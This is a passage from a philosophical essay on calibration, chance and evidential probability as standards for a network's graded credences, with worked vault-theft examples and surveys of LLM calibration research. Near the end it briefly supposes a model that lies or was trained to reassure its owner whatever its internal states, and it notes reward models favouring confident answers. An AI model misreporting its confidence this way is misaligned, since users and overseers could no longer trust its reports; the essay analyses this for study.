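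Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) proves that a forecaster whose credences obey the laws of probability, and who revises them in the standard way as results come in, expects to be calibrated in the long run. Suppose that predictor C treats each flicker as an independent event with a known probability of 0.4. It gives probability 1 to the claim that the frequency of thefts will approach 0.4. If the frequency stays at 0.1, C was certain of something false. This makes a failure of calibration look much like a false belief.

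Dawid, however, thought the theorem had destructive implications for the theory that coherence is all we can require of credences. Forecasters are often miscalibrated, and a sensible one allows for this, but a coherent one gives being miscalibrated itself a probability of 0. In the example, C's own credences give it no reason to abandon 0.4, however many years of contrary results it receives, because it was certain of the probability from the start.

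### Objections to the standard

Every coherent forecaster is practically certain of being calibrated in the long run. Seidenfeld (1985), in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, used this fact to argue against calibration, since the prospect of long-run calibration gives no coherent forecaster a reason to prefer someone else's opinions.

According to Seidenfeld, a calibration score rewards people in the short run for hiding what they know. Suppose the owner has B's microphone and is about to forecast a hundred flickers. On the 20 nights with a noise, the owner's credence in a swap is 0.5, independently for each night, and on the other 80 it is 0. The number of swaps has a mean of 10 and a variance of 5. If the owner reports these credences, the expected miscalibration is 0.2 × 5/20², or 0.0025. If the owner reports 0.1 every night instead, the expected miscalibration falls to 5/100²,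 or 0.0005. The frequency in a group of 100 is easier to predict than the frequency in a group of 20, so the owner can expect a better calibration score by ignoring the microphone. Under the Brier rule, the owner does better by reporting the actual credences, with an expected penalty of 0.05 rather than the 0.09 for reporting 0.1 every night.

A predictor with no information can still guarantee perfect calibration. If it gives 0.5 to "swapped" and 0.5 to "not swapped" every night, exactly half of those claims will be true.

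Joyce rejected calibration as a substitute for distance from the truth, because credences can all move closer to the truth and yet become less calibrated. Suppose predictor D gives "swapped" 0.9 on each of the ten nights with a swap and 0.05 on each of the other ninety. D is closer to the truth than A on all hundred nights. Yet A is perfectly calibrated and D is slightly miscalibrated, because there was a swap on every night when D gave 0.9 and on none of the nights when it gave 0.05.

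These objections are decisive against using calibration as the only measure of how good a set of credences is, but they are less damaging to the claim that miscalibration is a kind of error. D is much more useful than A, but its 0.9 still understates how often swaps happen on such nights. If a state's content is the frequency of swaps on nights like this one, as on one version of the content reading, then the state is true if it matches that frequency and false otherwise. This proposal needs an account of which nights are "like this one".

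### Which nights belong together

The predictor gives 0.1 on a night with a flicker and a noise, and thieves swap the diamond. That night belongs to many classes, and the frequency of swaps is different in each:

| Class of nights | Nights | Swaps | Frequency | Verdict on 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nights | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | Too high |
| Flicker | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | Calibrated |
| Flicker and noise | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | Too low |
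| This night only | 1 | 1 | 1 | Too low |

This is the reference class problem, which also arises for theories that define probability as frequency. Regrouping the nights changes whether the predictor counts as calibrated, even though the predictor and the diamond stay the same.

When we measure calibration within narrower classes, missing resolution counts as miscalibration. If we divide the hundred flickers by whether there was a noise, A's 0.1 is too low on 20 nights and too high on the other 80. Its miscalibration is then 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.1², or 0.04, which equals the resolution that B has and A lacks. If each night is its own class, A's miscalibration rises to 0.09, its entire Brier penalty. As the classes shrink, the standard of frequency gradually becomes the standard of truth, so calibration is a separate standard only if something stops us from dividing the nights further.

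Van Fraassen and Abner Shimony, who defended similar views, treat the relation that determines which claims are similar as part of the believer's own state. They put some constraints on this relation but do not suppose that it has one correct version. For the vault, this means that *r* is calibrated if the predictor classes nights by whether the camera flickered. But this answer is too generous to crude predictors. If a predictor failed to distinguish noisy nights from silent ones, we could not fault its 0.1 as too low on noisy nights, precisely because of that failure.

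The usual definition of calibration groups together all the claims that received the same number, which can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a predictor gives "swapped" 0.1 on a hundred nights with a flicker and on a hundred others with dust on the lens, and there were 20 swaps on the flicker nights and none on the dust nights. A tenth of all these claims were true, so 0.1 was calibrated overall, but it was too low for flickers and too high for dust. If different internal states produced the two sets of forecasts, both states were miscalibrated.

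The most common measure of calibration, expected calibration error, adds another layer of grouping by sorting probabilities into ranges called bins. It averages the gaps between the mean probability in each bin and the fraction of claims that were true, weighting each bin by the number of claims in it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the result depends on choices of bins that researchers rarely justify. In an extreme case, a predictor might give a probability of 0 on 50 nights that include all ten swaps and 0.2 on 50 nights without any. If one bin runs from 0 to 0.25, the mean probability and the frequency of swaps in it are both 0.1, so the measured error is zero even though the predictor gave the higher probability to the nights without swaps.

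Grouping by internal state seems like the right choice for judging whether *r* is wrong, but in a real network the activations on two nights are almost never identical. Someone has to decide which differences to ignore. If they ignore none, each state occurs only once and has no calibration.

### Reliable ways of forming credences

Epistemologists face a similar problem in deciding when a credence is justified. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. A credence of 0.7 is neither true nor false, so reliabilists need another account of reliability for credences. In *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, Dunn (2015) argues that a process is reliable to the extent that it is calibrated.

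Dunn's main argument is that the Brier penalty wrongly ranks how well justified credences are. One process assigns 0.7 to "there is a cardinal in the tree" whenever it detects a red patch, and there is a cardinal 70 percent of those times. Another assigns 0.6 to "there is a blue jay in the tree" whenever it detects a blue patch, and there is a blue jay 95 percent of those times. The second process has the lower average Brier penalty, 0.17 compared with 0.21. Yet the first responds to its evidence as well as it could, while the second should assign 0.95. Dunn concludes that the credences about cardinals are better justified, as their calibration suggests.

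The same paper describes two medical tests that resemble predictors A and B. The first gives each of 100 patients with swelling a 0.7 probability of having a broken finger, and 70 of them have one. The second also takes pain into account. It gives a probability of 0.5 to the 50 patients with little pain, 25 of whom have a broken finger, and 0.9 to the 50 with a lot of pain, 45 of whom do. Any doctor would choose the second test. Dunn replies that the tests are equally reliable but the second is more informative, much as "the finger is broken" is more informative than "the finger is broken or jammed", even if two doctors who say these things are right equally often.

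Dunn also argues that a process's actual record doesn't settle whether it is calibrated. He imagines a professor who lies to every other student who asks a question. By chance, Jane has always been an even-numbered visitor and heard the truth, but asking this professor is not a reliable way to form beliefs. Dunn therefore counts the cases that could easily have happened, keeping lasting patterns fixed and letting accidents vary. In the vault example, if thieves could just as easily have struck on 40 of the hundred nights, A was not calibrated in Dunn's sense, even though its record was perfect.

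*Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* (Tang, 2016) argues that calibration is not enough to make a credence justified. Suppose a forecaster knows that it rains on a fifth of all days and gives rain a probability of 0.2 every morning without looking at the weather data. The forecaster is calibrated, but if strong evidence of rain arrives and the forecaster ignores it, 0.2 is no longer justified. Tang proposes two conditions for a justified credence of *x*. First, it must rest on some ground, such as an experience or a memory, and claims of that kind must be true with a frequency of about *x* given that ground. Second, the believer must have no fuller ground that would support a different number. Tang defines frequency as how often the claims would be true over many similar cases, including hypothetical ones. *What is justified credence?* (2017) argues that Dunn's account and Tang's,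 properly understood, agree about every case.

Tang's second condition gives a plausible answer for the noisy nights. If the microphone is not connected to the predictor, the flicker is the predictor's only evidence, and 0.1 is justified. If the network registers the noise but does not use it, the numbers and the diamond are the same, but 0.1 is unjustified because the flicker and the noise together support 0.5.

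The first condition still requires a reference class. Tang describes Ida, who has a credence of 0.9 that Darwin was born in 1809 because her biology teacher said so. We could judge the credence by how often Ida's teacher is right about Darwin, how often teachers are right, or how often people with low voices are right. Following William Alston, Tang suggests choosing the class by looking at the psychological mechanism that produced the credence. If that mechanism responds to anything the teacher says about Darwin, whatever the pitch of the voice, then the reference class is the teacher's statements about Darwin. Tang admits that it is a substantial assumption that there is a definite mechanism with definite inputs.

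The suggestion is easier to apply to a network than to Ida, since researchers can change one feature of the input at a time and see whether the state changes. If adding a noise makes no difference to *r* but removing the flicker makes *r* disappear, nights with a flicker are the relevant class. But a large network may respond slightly to nearly everything, and then we still have to decide how large a response matters. Also, Tang's theory concerns whether a credence is justified, and a justified credence could still be wrong.

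### Calibration about text and about the world

A language model can be calibrated about the tokens in a text without being calibrated about the facts the text describes. It is calibrated about tokens if, for example, a tenth of the tokens to which it gives 0.1 come next in the text. Suppose that guards write "the diamond is safe" in the logbook on 98 of the hundred nights with a flicker, because they miss most of the thefts. A model that gives "safe" 0.98 on those nights is calibrated about the logbook, but 0.98 is too high as a probability that the diamond is safe, since it is safe on only 90 of them. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) makes the same point: a high probability means that a text is typical, not that it is correct.

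A model can also be calibrated about tokens and still produce nonsense. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) points out that old trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated in this way but mostly generate gibberish.

The two kinds of calibration differ less on multiple-choice questions, where a single token such as "B" is the whole answer, than on open questions, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, dealt with this by sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. They took the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right. If a model is calibrated in this sense, the most common answer is right on 70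 percent of the questions where it makes up 70 percent of the samples.

More than 650 experiments tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematical problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models, which have been through pretraining but no further training, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence. Small models were calibrated about as well as large ones, although they gave fewer right answers.

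Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining. Suppose a model assigns its top answer a probability of 0.7 on a set of questions, but that answer is right only 60 percent of the time. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the average penalty by about 0.02. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when no such adjustment, based only on the model's confidence, would reduce the penalty. Pretraining should make these easy improvements, provided the model can estimate before it starts writing how likely it is to give each answer.

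This condition often fails when a model reasons step by step, because the model can't predict its answer until it has finished reasoning. As the theory predicts, reasoning made base models poorly calibrated on mathematics. They were underconfident, since the most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples. In a further test, Qwen2.5 models were better calibrated when they were easier to train, using a small add-on, to predict their own distribution of answers.

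The results are about the world only because the researchers checked the answers against known facts. They also hold for particular sets of questions, and Nakkiran and colleagues note that their definition of calibration depends crucially on the set. A model calibrated on trivia as a whole could be overconfident about rivers and underconfident about kings.

### Why calibrated models state falsehoods

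Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model must sometimes generate falsehoods, even if everything in its training data is true. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule allows one to work out. Leaving out terms that are usually small, it implies that

$$\text{rate of falsehoods} \;\geq\; \text{share of facts seen exactly once} - \text{miscalibration}$$

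Suppose that a fifth of the training statements each report a lunch that appears nowhere else in the data. By an estimate dating back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, about a fifth of new statements will report lunches absent from the data. A calibrated model must assign at least roughly that much probability to unfamiliar lunches. But it cannot distinguish the true reports from the false ones, and there are vastly more false ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods. This statistical reason for error does not apply to facts that appear many times, such as the titles of well-known articles.

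In this theorem, a model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often people state pieces of information. The pieces of information to which it gives a certain probability must, on average, appear with that frequency in the language from which the training data came. This kind of calibration applies to meanings and not just tokens, but it still compares the model with text.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the result to models that can answer questions or say "I don't know". If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. They also argue that pretraining leads to the calibration the result requires, since a model without it could lower its penalty by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

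Neither paper concludes that falsehoods are inevitable. A system that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never state one. The theorem implies that such a system cannot be calibrated in the relevant sense, because its output no longer matches the distribution of ordinary text.

The theorem does not show that the model's degrees of confidence are wrong. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Over many such people, each probability is calibrated, including the low one it gives the true date. But if the model has to name a date and picks one at random according to these probabilities, its answer will be false 364 times out of 365, because it has to turn a spread of small probabilities into a single statement.

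### What further training does

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. This post-training often damages calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterward. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the open model Mistral 7B. The base version was fairly well calibrated, and so was a second version trained to imitate example answers, a method that also uses the logarithmic penalty. The third version, which was then trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, was not well calibrated.

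Training that rewards only right answers can make a calibrated model overconfident. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and both probabilities are calibrated. If it samples its answers from these probabilities, it will be right 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 percent, of the time. If it always gives the first answer, it will be right 60 percent of the time. The training therefore pushes the 0.6 toward 1, although the answer is no more likely to be true than before.

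Research from 2026 suggests other causes of overconfidence. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* gives a mathematical account in which reinforcement learning raises a model's confidence because the model's internal representations of different inputs are very similar. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites evidence that the models that supply the rewards often favor confident answers, whether or not the answers are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user supplies it. They also checked the public reports on recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no measure of calibration in any of them.

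Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" encourage guessing too. A model with a credence of 0.1 in an answer scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the credence is higher than *t*. With a threshold of 0.5, a guess at a credence of 0.1 would lose 0.8 points on average.

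Overconfident models can still have useful information about which tasks they can do. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three families, up to GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, how likely they were to succeed at each of 1,140 programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at giving higher probabilities to the tasks they could do than to those they could not.

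In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, but those probabilities were too high, so the models accepted too many contracts. After seeing some of their own failures, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 earned considerably more. They had become only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do, and most of the increase in earnings came from accepting fewer contracts.

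## Error as departure from chance or from the evidence

Whether state *r* is calibrated depends on which nights we group together. Objective chance would give us a standard for a single night. A chance is a probability that exists in the world regardless of anyone's opinion, such as the probability that a radioactive atom will decay within a year.

### Chance as the target

The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in an unpublished manuscript that credence aims at chance just as belief aims at truth. As Tang explains it, a credence of *x* in a claim is vindicated if the claim's objective chance is *x*.

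Suppose the camera flickers at midnight and the thieves then use a random device that gives a 0.1 chance that they will swap the diamond at one o'clock. At midnight *r* is exactly right, both on the ten nights when they swap it and on the ninety when they don't. A predictor that gives 0.4 is off by 0.3 every night, even though it is closer to the outcome on the ten nights when they swap it. We don't need to group nights, because 0.1 would be correct even if the camera had flickered only once.

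Pettigrew (2012), in *Accuracy, Chance, and the Principal Principle*, made this idea precise by putting chances in place of truth values in Joyce's dominance argument. The Principal Principle, due to David Lewis, is the rule that credences should follow known chances:

$$C(X \mid \rho_{ch}) = ch(X \mid E)$$

Here $C$ is a person's credence, $\rho_{ch}$ is the claim that the function $ch$ gives the objective chances, and $E$ is the person's total evidence. Someone who is sure that the chance of rain is 0.76, given all her evidence, should have a credence of 0.76 in rain. Pettigrew proved that if credences break either the laws of probability or this principle, some other set of credences obeys both and is closer to every possible set of chances. For example, if the chance of a swap must be either 0.1 or 0.4, a credence of 0.9 is farther from both than 0.4 is.

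Pettigrew later gave up this argument. According to Cariani's *Chance, Credence and Circles* (2016), he came to regard chances as "information-losing summaries of the truths", which someone who cares about accuracy has no clear reason to match. The newer argument measures inaccuracy from the truth again and uses chances only to calculate a credence's expected inaccuracy. Because the Brier rule is strictly proper, the credence equal to the chance has the lowest expected penalty, so both arguments support a credence of 0.1 at midnight. If a theft then occurs, that credence is still faultless when measured against the chance, but its inaccuracy when measured against the truth is 0.81, although no other credence had a lower expected penalty.

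The newer argument assumes that it is irrational to choose an option if every possible chance function gives some alternative a higher expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* grants that a full justification must explain why chances have this authority. Cariani adds that the rule can conflict with the usual advice to choose the option with the highest expected value by one's own credences, and sees little reason to prefer the rule apart from a wish to derive principles like Lewis's.

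Making chance the target also penalizes foresight. Tang raises this problem for a related theory, on which a credence is justified if it comes from a process that tends to match the chances. An omniscient being would give every truth a credence of 1, and so would often miss the chances. If it guarded the vault, it would be off by 0.9 on each night with a swap and by 0.1 on every other night, though it would never be mistaken about the diamond. One could reply that claims about undecided future events are not yet true or false, so even an omniscient being could not be certain of them. Tang accepts that this reply is available, but it makes the standard depend on a controversial view about the future.

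### Events that are already settled

Chances change over time. The chance of a swap might be 0.02 at noon, 0.1 at midnight and nearly 1 once the device has signalled the thieves to go in. On the usual view, an event that has already happened has a chance of 1, because it can no longer fail to happen.

Suppose the predictor enters state *r* at two o'clock, an hour after any swap. The chance of a swap is now 1 on ten nights and 0 on ninety, so the distance from the chance is 0.9 or 0.1, the same as the distance from the truth. For settled events, chance and truth are the same standard. Chance could still be a separate standard for forecasts of what would happen if someone carried out a plan, but not for whether the diamond is genuine now.

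A defender could use the chance at some earlier time, but would have to say which time. The figure of 0.1 was higher than the chance at noon and far lower than the chance at half past midnight, when the thieves were on their way. Cariani describes versions of Lewis's principle that use the chances at the beginning of the world's history, which never change. The initial chance that someone would steal this diamond tonight was presumably minute. We get a figure near 0.1 only if we take the initial chance *given* certain facts, such as that there is a vault of this kind and that its camera flickered at midnight. The principle does this by including $E$. We then have to decide which facts to include, and the obvious choice is the predictor's evidence.

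Mathematical truths are a harder case still, because their chance was always 1. Suppose we ask a network for the digit of pi in decimal place $10^{100}$. It cannot compute the answer, so it gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. Measured against the chances, it is off by 0.9 about the right digit and by 0.1 about each of the other nine. Yet the network does not seem to be at fault for answering this way. Its total Brier penalty is 0.9, whereas a network that was certain of one digit would get a penalty of 2 unless it happened to be right.

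Tang has a similar example about ordinary facts. Jack makes several statements, each with a chance of either 1 or 0. We know only that 60 percent of the time he says something he knows to be true, and the rest of the time something he knows to be false. A credence of 0.6 in each statement seems justified, although it never matches the chance.

Hájek's proposal can survive these cases, because a blameless credence may differ from the chance just as a justified belief may be false. But in both cases differing from the chance is the same as differing from the truth, so chance adds nothing to existing measures of inaccuracy. If we think that nothing went wrong with the 0.1 or the 0.6, we need a standard that takes account of the evidence the network or the listener had.

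### Whose evidence

Evidential probability seems to be such a standard. Buchanan and Dogramaci describe it as how plausible a claim is in itself, updated on a body of evidence. If the evidence settles that the chance is 0.1, the evidential probability is also 0.1, so the two standards agree about undecided events whose chances we know. They differ about a swap that has already happened, because a flicker can support a probability of 0.1 even when the chance is 1.

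Evidence may not always determine a precise probability. Buchanan and Dogramaci allow that someone's evidence might not do so for rain in Paris in exactly 100 years. The same might be true of the evidence available to a network that gave a swap a probability of 0.1 after processing footage unlike anything in its training. If so, we could not say that the network had departed from the evidence.

We also have to say which evidence counts. Suppose that the stone's glint is slightly dimmer than usual on eight of the ten nights with a swap, and on two of the ninety other nights with a flicker. The predictor receives the pixels that show this, but it enters state *r* whether or not the glint is dim. Suppose also that a very long calculation about light, using the same pixels, would reveal whether the stone is glass. If the training data show the same frequencies as the 1,000 nights, four bodies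 of evidence give four different probabilities on a night with a swap and a dim glint:

| Evidence | Probability of "swapped" | Verdict on 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data alone | 0.01 | Too high |
| Training data and the flicker | 0.1 | Right |
| Training data, the flicker and the dim glint | 0.8 | Too low |
| All that anyone could compute from the data and pixels | 1 | Too low |

Tonight's input alone doesn't determine a probability, because footage of a flicker doesn't show how often flickers accompany thefts. That information has to come from the training data.

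The third row also implies that 0.1 is too high even on the two nights when someone swapped the diamond but the glint looked normal. Only two of the 90 flickers with a normal glint coincide with a swap, so the evidence supports a confidence of about 0.02.

The second row has the advantage of including only what the network used. Tang's condition that the believer have no fuller ground favors the third row. *What is justified credence?* treats the two standards as two kinds of justification. Suppose you draw a ball from an urn of balls, half white and half black, and see that it is white and numbered 73, but give "ball 73 is white" a credence of 0.5 because you consider only the number. Your credence has the first kind of justification but not the second. State *r* is in the same position when the glint is dim.

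The standard in the fourth row becomes the standard of truth whenever the footage contains enough detail to settle the matter. This is hard to avoid because, as the case of Amy's package showed, the usual mathematics of probability requires certainty of every logical truth. In *Probability and Propositions*, Chalmers shows how this requirement also affects what people should conclude from new evidence. In his example, Jones learns something that implies a further claim only with the help of a very complicated logical truth. In theory, Jones should become certain of the further claim at once, even though he has no idea that it follows.

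A predictor that has the pixels but hasn't done the long calculation is like Jones. Similarly, if we extend the requirement from logic to arithmetic, the correct digit of pi has an evidential probability of 1 whatever the evidence is. The case that was a problem for chance is therefore the same problem for evidence, unless we limit what counts as computable.

That limit is hard to set. Tang discusses a similar problem about which ways of forming credences count as available to someone. Hardly anyone's uncertain credences are good enough if every physically possible way counts, but the standard is too lenient if only those within the person's actual abilities do. Tang imagines someone who knows that *q* is false and that *p* would imply *q*, but who can't draw the inference and so has a low credence that *p* is false. That credence is poor however limited the person's abilities are. By the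 same reasoning, a predictor that could never learn to use the glint would still have a worse credence than its input supports. The third row therefore seems the best choice for a clue as simple as a dim glint. But it isn't obvious where, between noticing a dim glint and carrying out the full calculation, a missed clue stops being a fault.

### False or unreasonable

Even if we could agree on the evidence, a network's state could depart from it without misrepresenting the world. We can test this by changing either the evidence or the world and leaving the other alone.

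Suppose thieves swap the diamond while feeding the predictor a recording of a quiet night. The predictor enters state *q* and gives "swapped" a probability of 0, which is very close to what its evidence supports but as far from the truth as possible. A live picture of an untouched diamond would have given it the same evidence and put it in the same state, so its inference is equally good in both cases. Now suppose another predictor gives "swapped" a probability of 0.99 whenever the camera flickers, whether or not the glint is dim. If the camera flickers and the glint is normal on a night when the diamond is swapped, this predictor is almost exactly right about the diamond, although its evidence supports a probability of only 0.02.

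Tang compares this to the difference between the most rational choice and the best one. The most rational choice has the highest expected value, but through bad luck it may turn out worse than another. Similarly, a credence can fit the evidence and still be inaccurate.

A credence can fit the evidence without coming from good inference. *What is justified credence?* describes someone who has learned that a fair die landed on 2 or 3, but whose credence of 0.5 in "even" rests only on the fact that the die is fair. That credence fits the total evidence, but arguably only by luck. A predictor could likewise arrive at the right figure despite ignoring two clues, if the clues happen to cancel out.

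Some departures from the evidence, however, do involve a mistake about the world. In this vault, eight out of ten flickers with a dim glint accompany a swap. If training left the predictor treating the glint as irrelevant to whether a stone is genuine, it is wrong about a regularity, as the controller was when it kept using *r* as 0.4 after the theft rate had fallen. But if the same network correctly treats a dim glint as a sign of glass when asked to sort photographs of stones, it has learned the general connection and failed to apply it to the vault. Engineers would need different remedies for the two faults, and only the first is clearly a misrepresentation. On the view that a credence is itself a belief about evidential probability, the second would be one too, because 0.1 would be a false belief about how likely the evidence makes the swap.

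### Where the right posterior is known

To tell bad inference from bad luck, we need to know what probability the evidence supports. Shai and colleagues can calculate it exactly in their experiments. They train transformers on text from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among hidden states and emits a symbol with each move. The network receives only the symbols. The researchers also know the rules of the process, so they can work out the posterior, the belief state an ideal observer would have after seeing the symbols so far.

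If $\eta$ is a row of probabilities for the hidden states and the next symbol is $x$, the new probabilities are

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The entry in row *i* and column *j* of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the process, starting in state *i*, emits *x* and moves to state *j*. $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the entries in the numerator. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

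Take the source that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. Call its states $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_R$, according to what comes next. An observer who doesn't know the position starts with (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and then sees a 1. The process could have been in $S_1$, which always emits a 1 and leads to $S_R$. This possibility has a weight of 1/3. Or it could have been in $S_R$, which emits a 1 half the time and leads to $S_0$. This has a weight of 1/6. It could not have been in $S_0$. In matrix form,

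$$\eta\, T^{(1)} = \left(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13\right)\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \left(\tfrac16,\, 0,\, \tfrac13\right)$$

The entries add up to 1/2, so the posterior is (1/3, 0, 2/3). If another 1 follows, the process can't have been in $S_0$, which emits only 0. It must have been in $S_R$ and is now in $S_0$, so the observer is certain that a 0 comes next.

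After the first 1, the process is in $S_0$ a third of the time. In those cases, a network with the exact posterior assigns $S_0$ a probability of only 1/3, for a Brier penalty of 0.44 on that claim, even though its inference is perfect. A network that assigned $S_0$ a probability of 1/2 would then be closer to the truth, but its probability would differ by 1/6 from the one the evidence supports. So in this setting inaccuracy and departure from the evidence are separate quantities, and we can calculate both.

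One of the sources that Shai and colleagues used has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. Each posterior gives a probability for each state, and they plotted it as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers then recorded the 64 activations in the network's final layer for every possible input and used linear regression to find the combinations that best predicted the correct probabilities. The predictions formed the same fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

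Several checks suggest that the regression did not create the pattern. The regression still worked when the researchers fitted it to 20 percent of the data and tested it on the other 80 percent. When they shuffled the correct probabilities among the inputs, it placed every input near the center of the triangle. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and its match with the exact posterior improved as the network's predictions improved. We would expect this gradual improvement if some of the remaining error in a partly trained network is a real departure from the evidence.

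Balcells and colleagues probed open language models for belief states and found a good but imperfect fit. Such a gap is hard to interpret, because the model may depart from the exact posterior or may contain it in a form that a probe reads imperfectly. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves one of their prediction tasks perfectly, although a linear regression can't recover the belief states from it. Failing to find the posterior is therefore weaker evidence that a model infers badly than finding it is that the model infers well.

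Shai and colleagues' experiments show that their networks reach the right probabilities, but they point out that they did not test whether the networks contain a mechanism for Bayesian updating. Their sources also had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. They argue that a network can predict as well as possible only if its activations have at least as many dimensions as the source has states. A source as complicated as natural language would need more dimensions than any network has, so a language model would have to compress its belief states. Some departure from the exact posterior then seems unavoidable, and it is an open question which distinctions a model would lose.

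An exact posterior is exact only for a given source, so we still have to decide whose evidence counts. Suppose someone alters the source after training so that its random bit is a 1 nine times out of ten. For the altered source, the correct probability of $S_0$ after a single 1 is 0.47, but a network with fixed weights still gives 1/3. That answer is right given the network's training data and the one symbol in its input, but too low for someone who has watched the new source for a week. With a real vault, nobody could write down the matrices, so we could not calculate what the footage supports even if we agreed on which evidence to use.

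## Finding a language model's degrees of confidence

So far we have supposed that state *r* serves as a probability of 0.1. With a real language model, researchers have to measure this number, and their method can introduce errors. Suppose a model reads the guards' notes each night, and researchers report that its confidence in "swapped" is 0.4 on nights with a flicker, although thieves strike on only one such night in ten. The model may use 0.4 in its computation. It may use 0.1, which the researchers' instrument converts to 0.4. Or it may use 0.1 but write "40 percent" when someone asks. The model has a mistaken graded state only in the first case.

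### Four ways to read confidence

Keeling and Street illustrate the usual methods with the question of who directed the film *Fight Club*. (It was David Fincher.)

| Method | What researchers do | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how confident it is that Fincher directed the film | It writes "75%" |
| Consistency | Ask who directed the film 100 times | It names Fincher 40 times, Coppola 35 times and Tarantino 25 times, which suggests a confidence of 0.4 |
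| Probability of "True" | Ask whether the claim is true or false and read the output probability of "True" | 0.75 |
| Probe | Train a small model on the activations for other sentences, then apply it to this one | 0.9 |

Keeling and Street doubt that stated confidence, consistency or output probabilities reliably reveal a model's credences. A model samples each token of its answer at random, with likelier tokens chosen more often, so it may write "93%" or "97%" even if "95%" is its most likely reply. Asking many times reduces this problem. But language models also learn to write as people do, and Keeling and Street cite a point by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could give calibrated numbers by imitating a calibrated person. Such numbers might be useful without being reports of the model's own confidence.

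Consistency depends on settings that the user chooses. A higher temperature makes the answers more varied, while a common sampling rule called top-p can make them less varied. Under top-p, the model samples from only its most probable tokens, just enough of them for their total probability to exceed *p*. Suppose that each director's name is a single token and that the model gives Fincher a probability of 0.4, Coppola 0.35 and Tarantino 0.25. If *p* is 0.5, only Fincher and Coppola remain, and the model names Fincher 53 percent of the time. If *p* is 0.3, it names Fincher every time and appears certain.

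Keeling and Street suggest setting both the temperature and *p* to 1, which leaves the trained probabilities unchanged. But the frequencies of one-token answers then approach the output probabilities, so any faults in those probabilities also affect the consistency measure. We would also need a reason to think that the spread of a model's answers reflects its credences, and Keeling and Street know of none.

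Output probabilities are hard to interpret as degrees of confidence because they apply to tokens rather than propositions. Suppose we ask "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and the model gives "Yes" 0.5, "Sure" 0.1, "No" 0.2, "Probably" 0.15 and irrelevant words 0.05. If only "Yes" counts, the model's degree of confidence is 0.5. If "Sure" counts as well, it is 0.6, but the probabilities for and against then add up to only 0.8. Dividing 0.6 by 0.8 to correct for this gives 0.75. This figure ignores "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim, and it is unclear how to combine its 0.15 probability with the 0.6 for a plain yes. Rewording the question as "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can also change the probabilities.

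Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, nevertheless define a model's credence in almost exactly this way:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Here $as(p)$ is the total probability of all the ways of assenting when the model is asked whether *p* is true, and $ds(p)$ is the total probability of all the ways of dissenting. Both totals exclude hedged answers because a rational speaker says "I am certain" only if their credence is high, and we couldn't check whether a model does this if its hedges helped determine its credence.

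Keeling and Street want evidence of a state that exists whether or not anyone asks about it, whereas Hofweber and colleagues define what they call revealed belief. Hofweber and colleagues accept that their definition doesn't work for a model that can lie. If a model had learned in training to reassure the vault's owner, the definition would give it a high credence that the diamond is safe, whatever its internal states were. The definition therefore can't help us tell whether a false answer reflects a mistaken internal state or misreports an accurate one.

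### What makes a state belief-like

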